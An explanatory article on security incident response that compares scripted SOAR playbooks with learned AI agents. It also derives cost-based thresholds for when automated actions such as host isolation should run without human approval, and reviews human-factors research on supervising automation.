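# Scripted playbooks and learned agents in security incident response: which decisions to give to each

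## Playbooks, agents and the decisions they make

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work starts from alerts, the short records that detection tools produce when activity on a machine, an account or a network matches a suspicious pattern. A person or a piece of software then decides whether the alert matters and what to do about it. Since the late 2010s, many SOCs have written some of these decisions down as playbooks, procedures that software carries out step by step. More recently, vendors have begun to sell learned agents, which use a trained model to choose each step as the case unfolds, and people make the remaining decisions.

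### From alert to recovery

Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2022), in *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, report that one SOC they visited took in up to 100 gigabytes of logs and alerts a day. Most SOCs load this data into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, a central store with search tools and detection rules. A junior or "tier 1" analyst watches the alerts, runs a roughly scripted set of checks on each, and decides whether to close it or pass it to a more experienced colleague, a first judgement called triage.

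Triage is hard because a detection rule can fire correctly on something harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call such alerts benign triggers. The activity matches the rule but is legitimate in that organisation, and only local context shows this. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the example of an administrator who installs updates through remote-control software, which can look much like an intruder's activity. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but closing a real one lets the attack continue, perhaps unnoticed, because a closed alert may never get a second look.

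If the attack is real, responders next contain it, which means stopping it from spreading. CISA lists isolating affected machines and network segments, updating firewall filters, blocking the sources of malware and changing administrators' passwords. Eradication, or removing the intruder's tools, has to wait until responders have collected evidence, because wiping a machine also wipes the traces on it. It should also wait until they have found every way back in, because intruders often keep several back doors and can use one to return to a machine they have just lost to cleaning. Timing is difficult because acting on the first infected laptop may warn the intruder, while waiting leaves the intruder inside.

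Recovery means rebuilding systems or restoring them from backups, checking that the backups are clean, reconnecting everything and watching for the problem to return. Meanwhile, the organization notifies outside parties. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, covers notices to affected customers, regulators and the police. Some deadlines are short, and a US civilian agency must notify CISA within one hour of determining that it has an incident.

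Eight decisions come up again and again in this work.

| Decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Someone or something searches logs, looks up an address, runs a file in isolation or copies a machine's memory and disk |
| Close an alert | The alert gets the label "harmless" and the investigation normally ends |
| Block an indicator | Firewalls or mail filters refuse an address, domain or file associated with an attack |
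| Isolate a workstation or server | The machine loses its normal network connections |
| Disable an account | A person or program can no longer sign in |
| Reset credentials | Old passwords or keys stop working and the owner needs new ones |
| Restore a system | Responders rebuild a machine from a clean copy and reconnect it |
| Notify outsiders | Customers, regulators, police or the public learn of the incident |

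Gathering evidence mostly reads data. Closing an alert changes only a label, but that label determines whether anyone looks at the alert again. Blocking, isolating, disabling, resetting and restoring are response actions in the strict sense, because they change a system in response to a suspected attack. A few are low-regret, meaning very unlikely to disrupt operations even if the suspicion is wrong, but that depends on the target, since the same command can isolate one laptop or the server that runs payroll.

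### A playbook and a phishing email

The software that runs playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response, a term that the research firm Gartner coined in 2017. Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, separates it from a SIEM by what it does: a SIEM collects and analyses logs, and only a SOAR platform carries out automated responses. (CISA's playbooks, by contrast, are documents for people to follow.)

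The response to phishing, fraudulent email that tries to steal a password or install malware, shows how a playbook runs. Suppose an employee receives an email about an unpaid invoice, with a link and an attachment, and reports it to the SOC. Palo Alto Networks' *Customize a playbook for a phishing use case example*, a guide to the security company's SOAR product, describes what happens next.

The report opens an incident of the type "phishing", which triggers the playbook. The script starts a timer, sends the employee an acknowledgement and extracts the message's sender, subject, links and attachments. It then runs the attachment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do no damage. It queries reputation services about each file, address and domain, and checks whether the sender's domain imitates another and whether the message came from its stated source. It also searches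 other emails for the same indicators.

The script then sets a severity score by taking the highest of several values, including the authenticity result, the reputation scores, any severity already on the incident, and a value for whether the incident involves a person or machine on the organisation's list of critical assets. A severity of 2 (medium) or more counts as malicious. Anything lower counts as undetermined and goes to an analyst, who reads the email and decides.

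Palo Alto Networks' *Phishing*, the reference page for the same playbook, describes two automated remedies for a malicious email, both off by default. One deletes copies of the message across the organisation, and the other blocks the indicators. With deletion on, the script finds the copies and then stops at an approval gate until an analyst approves. With automatic blocking on, the script blocks every malicious indicator without approval. If automatic blocking is off, the analyst picks which indicators to block, if any. For one type of mail connection, deletion can be either soft, which leaves the message recoverable, or hard, which destroys it.

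A run should also leave a log. ServiceNow's *Run the automated phishing response playbook flow* (2026) describes a rival product whose script opens a task on the incident before each main block of work and closes it afterwards. The script adds a note when it has confirmed a threat and another just before containment, and staff can open an execution view with the details of the run. For the invoice email, the log would show the indicator lookups, the confirmed threat, the search for other recipients, the blocking at step 20 and the deletion of the emails at step 22. ServiceNow describes no approval gate before either action. The playbook's last step reminds the analyst to save the records.

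### The same email in an agent's hands

A language-model agent receives the alert, some instructions and a set of tools, but no flow chart. The model then generates text that either calls a tool or gives a verdict. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on agents that do security work, describes the core of these agents as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons about the result before choosing again. The ReAct pattern interleaves written reasoning with tool calls in this way.

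In an invented run on the invoice email, the model writes that the sender's address differs by one letter from a known supplier's, and calls a tool that searches past mail from that supplier. The program around the model runs the search and adds the result, two years of messages from the correctly spelled domain, to the text the model reads next. The model writes that this looks like impersonation, though the supplier may have changed its domain, and calls a registration lookup, which shows that the sender's domain is four days old. The model then calls a sandboxed browser, which shows that the link leads to a copy of the company's login page. It searches the sign-in logs for anyone who has used the copy and finds one employee. The agent returns the verdict "attack" and recommends resetting that employee's password.

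Nobody had told the agent beforehand to follow a mail search with a registration lookup or to check the sign-in logs. The phishing playbook would not have found the employee who typed in a password unless someone had added a step to do so. But an agent also has to judge when it has looked enough, whereas a script makes all the lookups on its path. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated a search that found nothing as support for closing the alert.

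Microsoft sells an agent that assesses emails employees report as suspicious, starting when the alert appears. If it judges an email harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the email malicious, it reports that verdict and leaves the incident open for an analyst. The agent can read email content and manage alerts, but none of the permissions Microsoft lists as required would let it delete a message or block a sender. Analysts can correct a verdict in ordinary language, and if they save the correction as a lesson, the agent applies it to similar emails later.

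The other kind of learned agent is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A training program adjusts the policy over many simulated attacks so that it earns a higher numerical reward. The trained policy then maps the observed state of a network directly to an action. It normally picks from a fixed menu, such as "isolate this host" or "restore that one", and writes no reasoning.

### Deterministic and auditable

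Much of the case for scripts rests on two words that people tend to use together, though they mean different things.

A procedure is *deterministic* if the same inputs always produce the same actions. Let x be the alert and s be everything else the procedure reads, such as lookup results, settings and lists of critical users. A deterministic procedure is a function, a = f(x, s), where a is an action or sequence of actions. A language model instead assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the program around it samples from those probabilities. This produces a distribution over actions, p(a | x, s), so the same email with the same tool results can end in a closed alert on one run and an escalation on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. Tsegai and colleagues kept it at 0.2 for four of the agent designs they studied. For a fifth, they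 raised it to 0.7, ran three investigations of every alert and took the majority verdict.

The s in the formula causes confusion in practice because it includes the results of any lookups. A playbook that consults a reputation service can pass an email on Monday and block an identical one on Tuesday because the service received new information about the domain overnight. The script is still deterministic, but nobody can reproduce Monday's decision without Monday's lookup results. A learned system can be deterministic too. A trained classifier will normally give the same email the same score unless someone updates it.

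A playbook with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every case the rule covers. In the phishing playbook that Palo Alto Networks documents, a critical user's involvement raises the severity to critical, the highest severity value applies, and a severity of 2 or more counts as malicious. Under these rules, a harmless newsletter would be classed as malicious every time it involved a finance director on the critical list. An organisation can change the criterion, and the remedies are off by default, but the fault is easy to overlook because each rule looks sensible alone. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of a more damaging version, in which a badly configured SOAR platform mistakes normal behaviour for an incident, isolates it and interrupts services. Once somebody has found the bad rule, however, one edit removes that error from every later case, and old cases can be used to test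 the edit.

A decision is *auditable* if someone who was not present can later use records the system could not have altered to establish what information the system had, what it did, which version of the script or model was running and on whose authority it acted. NIST similarly tells organisations to record the actions of an investigation and preserve the records' integrity and provenance. The decisions of a script that keeps no log are not auditable, even if the script is deterministic. An agent can meet most of these requirements if every tool call and result goes into a protected log.

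Some designers have built such logs. In *TraceScope* (2026), an agent explores a suspicious link as an ordinary user would, while a separate background service records the session in a bundle that cannot be changed afterwards, so the evidence does not depend on the agent's account. These designers seem to be ahead of the field, since Nie and colleagues conclude from their 100 papers that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

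An agent's written reasoning looks like an audit trail but is a poor substitute for one. In a playbook, the condition "severity is at least 2" causes the branch, so changing the number changes the behaviour. In an agent, the same model generates both the explanation and the action, with the whole email as input. The explanation may cite the sender's domain when another feature of the message led to the verdict, perhaps one that the attacker planted. The reasoning can also change when the evidence has not. In one design that Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent reviewed its own verdicts and changed 95 of them, 74 without retrieving any new record. Microsoft gives analysts both an explanation of each verdict and logs of the agent's activity. An auditor should start from the logs, which show what information the agent had, and check the explanation against them.

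### Who chooses and who approves

Arguments about automation in SOCs often conflate whether a script or an agent chooses an action with whether a person must approve it before it happens. Scripts and agents can both be set up to act on their own or to wait for approval.

| | No approval of the individual case | A person approves each case |
|---|---|---|
| Script chooses | ServiceNow's flow blocks malicious indicators and deletes the emails | Palo Alto Networks' playbook finds copies of the email and waits for an analyst before deleting them |
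| Agent chooses | Microsoft's agent closes the alert on an email that it classifies as harmless | An agent proposes disabling an account, and the command runs only if an analyst agrees |

The bottom-right case is hypothetical. Microsoft's agent comes close when it handles malicious emails, but it gives the analyst a verdict, and the analyst then chooses the response instead of just approving one.

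An analyst can approve a class of actions in advance or approve each action individually. Palo Alto Networks' *Phishing Triage and Response* describes a script that scores the domains behind a phishing alert and automatically blocks the high-risk email addresses. The company's *Phishing Alerts Investigation* script requires an analyst's initial approval before any action, but the analyst gives that approval in advance through the playbook's settings. At an approval gate, a person reviews the specific email before it is deleted. The difference matters when a vendor promises "human approval", because in the weaker sense, switching on any script counts as approval.

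Gates can also apply to decisions that change no system. When the phishing playbook in the table classifies an email as harmless, by default it sends the email to an analyst for review before closing the incident, though one setting removes this step. The protection any gate gives depends on the reviewer, who may simply follow the machine's advice, a tendency known as automation bias.

Permissions are a separate control that limits what the software can do, regardless of what it chooses or who approves. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small trial in which a governance layer restricted a language-model agent to read-only actions and logged all its decisions. The trial also compared the agent with fixed rules on the same alerts. The agent caught the one attack that the rules missed, but six synthetic alerts provide very little evidence about which is better.

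### Hybrids

The phishing playbook is already a hybrid, because its script calls trained models. One predicts the type of phishing. Another tool scores links from the email, three by default, and sets the severity to medium for a suspicious link and high for a malicious one. Palo Alto Networks warns that this tool can err. Since medium severity is enough to count the whole email as malicious, a wrong score for one link can trigger the remediation steps that a person scripted in advance.

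A full agent can fill the same slot. The script gathers a standard set of evidence, asks the agent for one of three answers (malicious, harmless, unsure) and branches on the reply. If the agent has no tools of its own, it can only choose among the script's existing branches, though it can still choose the wrong one.

In the reverse arrangement, the agent is in charge and uses playbooks as tools. Nie and colleagues list SOAR systems among the tools that security agents can call. Such an agent might investigate freely and then call a playbook named "isolate workstation", which checks that the machine is not a critical server, cuts its connections and opens a ticket. The agent decides whether and when to isolate the machine, while the playbook determines how. A deterministic verifier, a program that applies fixed rules, can check the agent's proposed action before the playbook runs. Even if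 neither the agent nor the playbook malfunctions, the agent may name the wrong laptop, and the playbook will then isolate it.

Tsegai and colleagues built a third kind, a fixed protocol with agents inside it. One agent decides what evidence to seek and a second runs the searches. When the first judges the evidence sufficient, or has used up its search budget for the round, it must commit to a verdict. A third agent then challenges that verdict without seeing the private reasoning behind it, and a fourth rules on the dispute or orders another round. Every step goes into a ledger that the agents can add to but not overwrite. The agents need concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. An empty search is no longer enough to close one, which takes either positive evidence that the alert is harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify stopping. The models still make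 every judgement about the alert, but people set the order of the steps and the standard of proof before it arrived.

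## Ranking response actions by the cost of a mistake

Isolating the wrong laptop costs one employee part of a working day, while isolating the wrong server may stop the company from taking orders. Before deciding who should control an action, a security team needs to estimate how much harm the action would do if the suspicion behind it is false, and how much harm waiting would do if the suspicion is true.

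### Benefit and regret

Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) points out that many organisations want their own staff to approve any response action on the network, yet for nearly two decades they have let antivirus vendors take the same actions without seeing the information or reasoning behind them. Because organisations already accept automation in practice, the laboratory concludes that they should ask when to automate an action rather than whether to. It proposes a matrix that rates each action by benefit (how much it protects) and regret (how much it could disrupt the business).

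| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Removing malware, or locking an account after repeated failed logins. Organisations commonly automate these already | Dealing with a compromised website that the business depends on, or installing urgent patches. People oversee the action, and the organisation's appetite for risk sets how closely |
| Low benefit | Blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted, or removing adware. The best place to add automation | A disruptive response to an unconfirmed threat. Investigate first, and do not automate |

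Kim Watson, who directed the technical side of the laboratory's automation programme, summarised low regret as "it's OK to be wrong as long as you're not sorry" in Route Fifty's *States testing automated, shared threat intelligence cut response time to minutes* (2020).

Since regret depends on the target, it helps to know when a given action is harmless. In *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators*, Frick (2021) recommends searching the organisation's own records before software blocks an address. If no person or tool there has ever contacted the address, a block can hardly disrupt anything, so software can add it without proof that the address is hostile. If the address is on a list of resources that operations rely on, the case goes to an analyst. US state and local governments have tried this in a pilot. CISA's page for the paper, *Applying Low Regret Methodology for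 Response to Indicators White Paper*, is now in an archive of possibly outdated material, but the test does not depend on any particular product.

An action can also move from one part of the matrix to another. Watson and Hancock (2018), in *Low-Regret Response Actions*, advise teams to ask their analysts which missing fact would have shown that an action was low-regret, and then to check whether anyone in the organisation already knows it. They also suggest running a response on a schedule, even when nothing is wrong. For example, a team that restarts a web server every Sunday knows fairly well how much harm an unnecessary restart on a Wednesday would do.

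The benefit scale is the weak part of the matrix. The laboratory puts confirmed threats at the high end and unconfirmed ones at the low end, which merges how likely an attack is with how much harm it would do. Responding to possible ransomware on a laptop counts as low-benefit until somebody confirms the infection, though stopping it early could prevent a lot of damage. The matrix also has no cut-off between low and high. Both problems go away if the team estimates likelihood and harm separately.

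### A threshold for acting first

In *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, Booker and Musman (2020) argue that some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response. They propose that the defending system weigh costs against benefits, using preferences that people supplied beforehand. A minimal version of that calculation needs three numbers.

Suppose an alert points to an attack, and software can either act at once or wait for a person to review the case. Assume for now that the review always reaches the right answer. Let

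- p be the probability that the attack is real,
- B be the damage avoided by acting now instead of after the review,
- C be the cost of acting when there is no attack.

Waiting does harm only if the attack is real, so its expected cost is pB. Acting first does harm only if the attack is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Acting first is better when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C).

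B covers only the damage an intruder would do between the alert and the review, so it is smaller than the total damage of the attack. In either case, the damage from before the alert has already happened, and the reviewer prevents any that would come after the review.

Two invented cases show how much the thresholds can differ. Mistakenly isolating an employee's laptop costs $200 in lost work and help-desk time, and isolating it before the review avoids $20,000 of damage if the attack is real. The threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. Mistakenly isolating the database that holds a retailer's orders costs $300,000 in lost sales, and acting early avoids $200,000 of damage if the attack is real. The threshold is 300,000 / 500,000, or 60%.

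Suppose an alert on either machine has a 30% chance of being real. For the laptop, the expected cost is $6,000 if the software waits for a reviewer and $140 if it acts first. For the database, the expected cost is $60,000 if it waits and $210,000 if it acts first. The software should therefore isolate the laptop and leave the database to a person, even though an attack on the database would do ten times as much damage while the reviewer decides.

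The laptop's threshold also permits many mistakes. At a probability of 2%, 49 of every 50 isolations would hit a harmless machine. Those 49 cost $9,800 and the one correct isolation saves $20,000, so the policy saves money overall, but the 49 employees may still object to it. If they start ignoring security staff or working around the controls, then $200 was too low for C.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a similar rule with two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor withholds treatment, above the higher one the doctor treats without further tests, and in between the doctor tests first. A SOC can likewise close the alert, review it before acting, or act and review afterwards. A review is worthwhile when p exceeds the cost of the review divided by the damage it would prevent. If half an hour of an analyst's time costs $50 and a missed attack on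 the laptop costs $100,000, the lower threshold is 0.05%. For the laptop, a review before acting makes sense only when p is between 0.05% and 1%. For the database, the range extends up to 60%, and it will contain most of the alerts that a person should review before the SOC acts.

### What waiting costs

B depends on how much an attacker can do while a request for approval sits in a queue. The usual measure is breakout time, the time between an intruder's arrival on one machine and their move to another. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives a similar mean of 34 minutes, with a minimum of 4, from that company's own cases.

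Recent attacks already look faster than these figures. Columbus (2026) reports in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time, which stood at 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. After its first attempt failed, an agent attacking an Argentine healthcare organisation took 29 seconds to switch tactics and target the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins. Seventeen minutes later it had extracted five scrambled passwords. In July 2026 an agent completed an entire attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a human-run criminal group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

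*Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that AI has cut the time for finding credentials, moving between machines and stealing data from days to minutes. Other attacks take longer. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a breach that took just under ten hours even though AI agents helped the intruder. Unit 42, the incident response arm of Palo Alto Networks, investigated it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Google's Mandiant unit, reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and that it was 122 days in espionage cases.

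Kutscher reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure needs particular care because such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The interval shrank partly because the first group now installs the second group's malware during the original infection, so 22 seconds is the time to transfer access, not the time to serious damage. The training organisation SANS cautions that each company's statistics reflect its own cases. Most of these companies also sell faster response.

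Defenders' delays can be far longer than any of this. In September 2026, AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. Columbus gives the institute's own timings: 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a staffed SOC should do much better. The detection figure is doubtful, because Columbus dates the attack to 21 September, while *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the institute noticed suspicious activity on the 24th.

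Even so, automation could have prevented only part of the damage. By the institute's account in Muncaster, the intruders gained full control of the first server within seconds. A response that began 19 minutes later could not have stopped that, so B excludes it. But automatic isolation at the moment of detection could have removed most of the following 28 hours. A very fast attacker therefore makes early action more valuable only if there is still something to protect when the alert arrives.

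To account for the queue in the laptop example, suppose that an intruder who spreads from it does $40,000 of damage, and that B is $40,000 multiplied by the chance that the intruder spreads before somebody answers the request.

| Time to an answer | Chance the intruder spreads first (invented) | B | Threshold for isolating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, analyst at the desk | 2% | $800 | 20% |
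| 30 minutes, busy queue | 50% | $20,000 | 1% |
| Overnight, nobody on duty | 100% | $40,000 | 0.5% |

A playbook could therefore reasonably ask permission at 2 p.m. and act alone at 2 a.m. The time of day matters less for the order database. If a slow night shift doubles its B to $400,000, the threshold drops from 60% to 43%, so the playbook should still wake someone for an alert with a 30% chance of being real. That person also needs the authority to act. Muncaster quotes a consultant who advises organisations to decide in advance who may order containment, since an hour spent finding the right manager adds as much to B as an hour in the queue.

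### What a mistake costs

C depends mainly on recoverability, which has five parts: whether an undo exists, how long people take to notice the error, how long they take to reverse it, what side effects remain afterwards, and what evidence the action destroys. For an action with an undo, a rough formula is

C = hourly cost × (hours to notice + hours to reverse) + lasting side effects.

The $200 for the laptop could come from four hours at $50 an hour, three before the employee reaches the help desk and one to reconnect the machine. The $300,000 for the database could come from three hours at $100,000 an hour, one to trace the outage to the isolation and two to bring the system back. If better monitoring and a rehearsed procedure cut those three hours to 18 minutes, C falls to $30,000 and the threshold falls from 60% to 13%. Practising how to reverse an action can therefore help make automation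 safe as much as a better detector can.

The five parts look quite different from one action to the next.

| Action | Undo | Time to notice an error | Time to reverse it | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Delete the rule | Minutes for a busy service, weeks for a rarely used one | Minutes | Lost messages or orders | Stays intact, but the team sees less of the attacker's traffic |
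| Isolate a host | Reconnect it, if the management link still works | Minutes for a laptop in use, perhaps overnight for a server | Minutes, or hours if someone must travel to it | Interrupted jobs, databases out of step | Disk and memory survive if the machine stays on |
| Disable an account | Enable it again | Minutes for a person, longer for an account that only programs use | Minutes, unless the administrators are locked out too | Failed jobs, missed work | Survives |
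| Wipe a machine | None, except a rebuild from a backup | Usually soon | Hours or days | Anything newer than the backup is gone | Gone, unless somebody copied it first |
| Restore from backup | Only if somebody saved the current state | Days, if a few records are missing | Hours or days | Lost recent data, and perhaps the intruder's tools again | The restore may overwrite it |

Even easily reversible actions in the table can't be undone until someone notices the mistake, and the time that takes varies widely. An employee who loses network access during working hours will complain within fifteen minutes, but a block on the address of a supplier who sends one file a month may go unnoticed for weeks, and then look like a fault at the supplier's end. A mistake affecting a program's account is even harder to notice, because the program may fail at night and leave an error message that mentions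 only a password.

By this measure, closing an alert is risky too, even though one click can reopen it. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, organisations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves only 52% of the time. If a wrongly closed alert leaves an intruder inside for the median 14 days, the time taken to notice the mistake outweighs every other factor.

Destroying evidence does the most harm when the attack is real, so the loss should be subtracted from B rather than added to C. Suppose wiping a machine immediately prevents $20,000 of damage but destroys traces that would have led responders to a second back door, which later costs $50,000. B is then minus $30,000, and no probability of a real attack is high enough to justify wiping the machine immediately. Evidence can also disappear while responders wait. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that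 used AI-written scripts to erase its traces, which is a reason to let software copy a machine's memory early.

The benefit of an action also depends on what responders have already done. Once a machine is isolated, wiping it ten minutes sooner prevents very little damage, so B is close to zero, the threshold is close to 100%, and a person can usually take the time to decide. Restoring a system sooner also brings little benefit, unless the system is already down and each hour of outage is expensive. Even then, speed is a poor reason to skip checking the backup. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backup systems and delete backup copies from cloud storage, so a team that counts an action as recoverable because it has a backup may find that the backup is gone. If an intruder had access for two weeks, last week's backup may also contain the intruder's tools.

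### Where the rule misleads

The rule needs a probability, but detection tools usually supply a score. A score of 80 out of 100 equals a probability of 80% only if about 80 of every 100 alerts with that score are real, a property called calibration. Estimating the probability by intuition is unreliable because real attacks are rare. For example, if one event in a thousand is an attack, a hypothetical detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events will produce alerts of which only about 9% are real.

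An error in the estimated probability hardly matters for the laptop, because 9% and 90% are both well above the 1% threshold. For the database, it can reverse the decision. If the software estimates 80% and the true probability is 40%, acting first has an expected cost of $180,000, compared with $80,000 for waiting. Rough estimates are good enough when B and C differ by a factor of a hundred, but when they are close, a team would need far more accurate estimates than most have.

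Reviewers make mistakes as well. Suppose a reviewer misses a share m of real attacks and wrongly approves a share f of actions against harmless targets, and would make the same errors whether the review came before or after the action. When the reviewer misses an attack, the intruder goes free in either case, so acting first gains nothing. When the reviewer approves a wrong action, the harm happens in either case, so waiting saves nothing. Acting first is then better when

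p(1 − m)B > (1 − p)(1 − f)C.

If m and f are equal, the threshold does not move. But a reviewer who approves almost everything has a high f and a low m. For the order database, with f at 80% and m at zero, the threshold drops from 60% to 23%. It drops because the gate still causes delay but no longer prevents most of the mistakes it is meant to catch, not because isolation has become safer. The sensible remedy is to improve the review.

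Attackers can exploit the rule because they choose some of the events that trigger a response. If accounts lock after repeated failed logins, which is one of the laboratory's examples of high benefit and low regret, anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole company by entering wrong passwords. An attacker can also forge traffic that seems to come from a payment provider, so that the victim's firewall blocks the provider. In both cases the software correctly detects an attack, but the response does the damage. So p must be the probability that acting on this particular target will stop the attack. For any trigger an outsider can set off, C should be the most damage an attacker could cause through the response, which may be far above the average.

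### When one error repeats

The threshold assumes that mistakes on different alerts are independent, but a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time it applies. If a detection rule matches a routine software update and a playbook then isolates 5,000 laptops, the mistake costs $1 million, even though isolating each laptop costs only $200.

The cost could easily be higher, because the $200 estimate was based on the help desk reconnecting the laptop within an hour. If all 5,000 laptops need a technician and the help desk can handle 50 an hour, the last employee waits 100 working hours and the average one waits 50. At $50 an hour, the total is $12.5 million. Security products have caused outages through repeated errors like this, and agents can make them too, because every copy of an agent runs the same model and may misread the same evidence in the same way.

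A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period. For example, a playbook might isolate up to 20 laptops in an hour, then stop and call a person. If that person answers within the hour, a faulty rule costs at most $4,000. By the 21st laptop, the company may have either an outbreak or a bad rule, and a person with a view of the whole network is better placed to judge which. The limit has to cover all playbooks and agents together, or ten of them could isolate 200 machines. In a real outbreak, the limit also leaves infected laptops connected, and an attacker could use up the allowance with 20 decoys. The call therefore has to reach someone who can raise the limit within minutes.

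An expiry time limits how long an unnoticed error lasts. If a block on an address lapses after 24 hours unless somebody renews it, the supplier with the monthly file is blocked for at most a day. Expiry suits address blocks because addresses change hands often and attackers can easily abandon them. It suits host isolation much less, because an infected machine would reconnect when the time ran out. For a host, a person should have to decide at the deadline whether to release the machine or keep it isolated.

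Protected-asset lists keep software from acting alone where a mistake would do the most damage. Frick's allow list does this for addresses, sites and files that operations use, and a similar list can name the order database, the domain controllers and the accounts that administrators need in an emergency. Software may gather evidence about anything on the list, but a person must approve any action against it. Such lists go out of date when a team moves an important service to a new server and forgets to add that server. They also cover the machines that intruders most want. The agent in Argentina was after the domain controller within half a minute of its first setback. Each entry therefore needs either an approver who can answer quickly or a narrower action that software may take in the meantime, such as cutting one suspicious connection.

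## Experiments on people supervising automation

The threshold calculation took the error rates of the person at the approval gate as given. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured such errors in simulated cockpits, spacecraft and power plants. They vary how much of a task the machine does, then record how people cope when the machine gives wrong advice or stops working.

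### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework divides a task into four stages, and a designer can choose a different level of automation for each.

| Stage | Task in a SOC | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
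| Acquiring information | Gathering evidence about a suspicious sign-in | The analyst picks the logs and software searches them | Software collects the evidence and filters out what looks irrelevant |
| Analysing information | Triage | Software highlights unusual features of the sign-in | Software gives a verdict, such as "stolen account" |
| Selecting an action | Choosing a response | Software lists possible responses | Software picks one, such as disabling the account |
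| Carrying out the action | Disabling the account | The analyst types the command | Software sends the command |

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-point scale for how much of a decision the machine makes. Low on the scale, the machine offers the person a set of options. Higher up, it chooses one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it decides and acts alone. A veto is a weaker check than an approval gate, because a playbook with a veto will disable an account if the analyst is away and doesn't respond, while one with a gate will wait for approval.

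A system is more automated when it works at a higher level within a stage or also takes on a later stage. This rule ranks most pairs of systems, but not pairs in which one does more of the analysis and the other does more of the acting. A SOC often faces such a pair when it compares an agent with a script. The agent may investigate an alert by itself and leave the response to an analyst, while a simple playbook blocks an address after a single reputation lookup. Nobody has a principled way to say which of the two is more automated. The experiments therefore help in deciding how much to automate, but much less in choosing between a script and an agent.

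### Eighteen experiments combined

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Three of its researchers later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). The lumberjack effect is named after the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The hypothesis is that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes matters worse when it fails.

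Few of the original experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the same conditions by result and recorded a tie wherever a difference was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. With an adjustment for ties, it is

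τ = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)),

where P is the number of pairs of conditions, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number that they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, −1 complete reversal, and 0 no overall relation.

One of the 18 experiments had four conditions, giving six pairs to compare. The most automated group performed best, the manual group performed worst, and the two groups in between tied. The more automated group therefore did better in five pairs and tied in the sixth, so tau is 5 / √(6 × 5), or 0.913. Results followed the degree of automation almost perfectly, but tau does not measure how much time automation saved, which could have been one second or one minute.

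| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. The meta-analysis counted some errors, including following wrong advice, as signs that people had lost situation awareness.

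The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the harm. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only effects in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the last two p-values to 0.062 and 0.098, above the customary limit of 0.05. The results were also inconsistent, as situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

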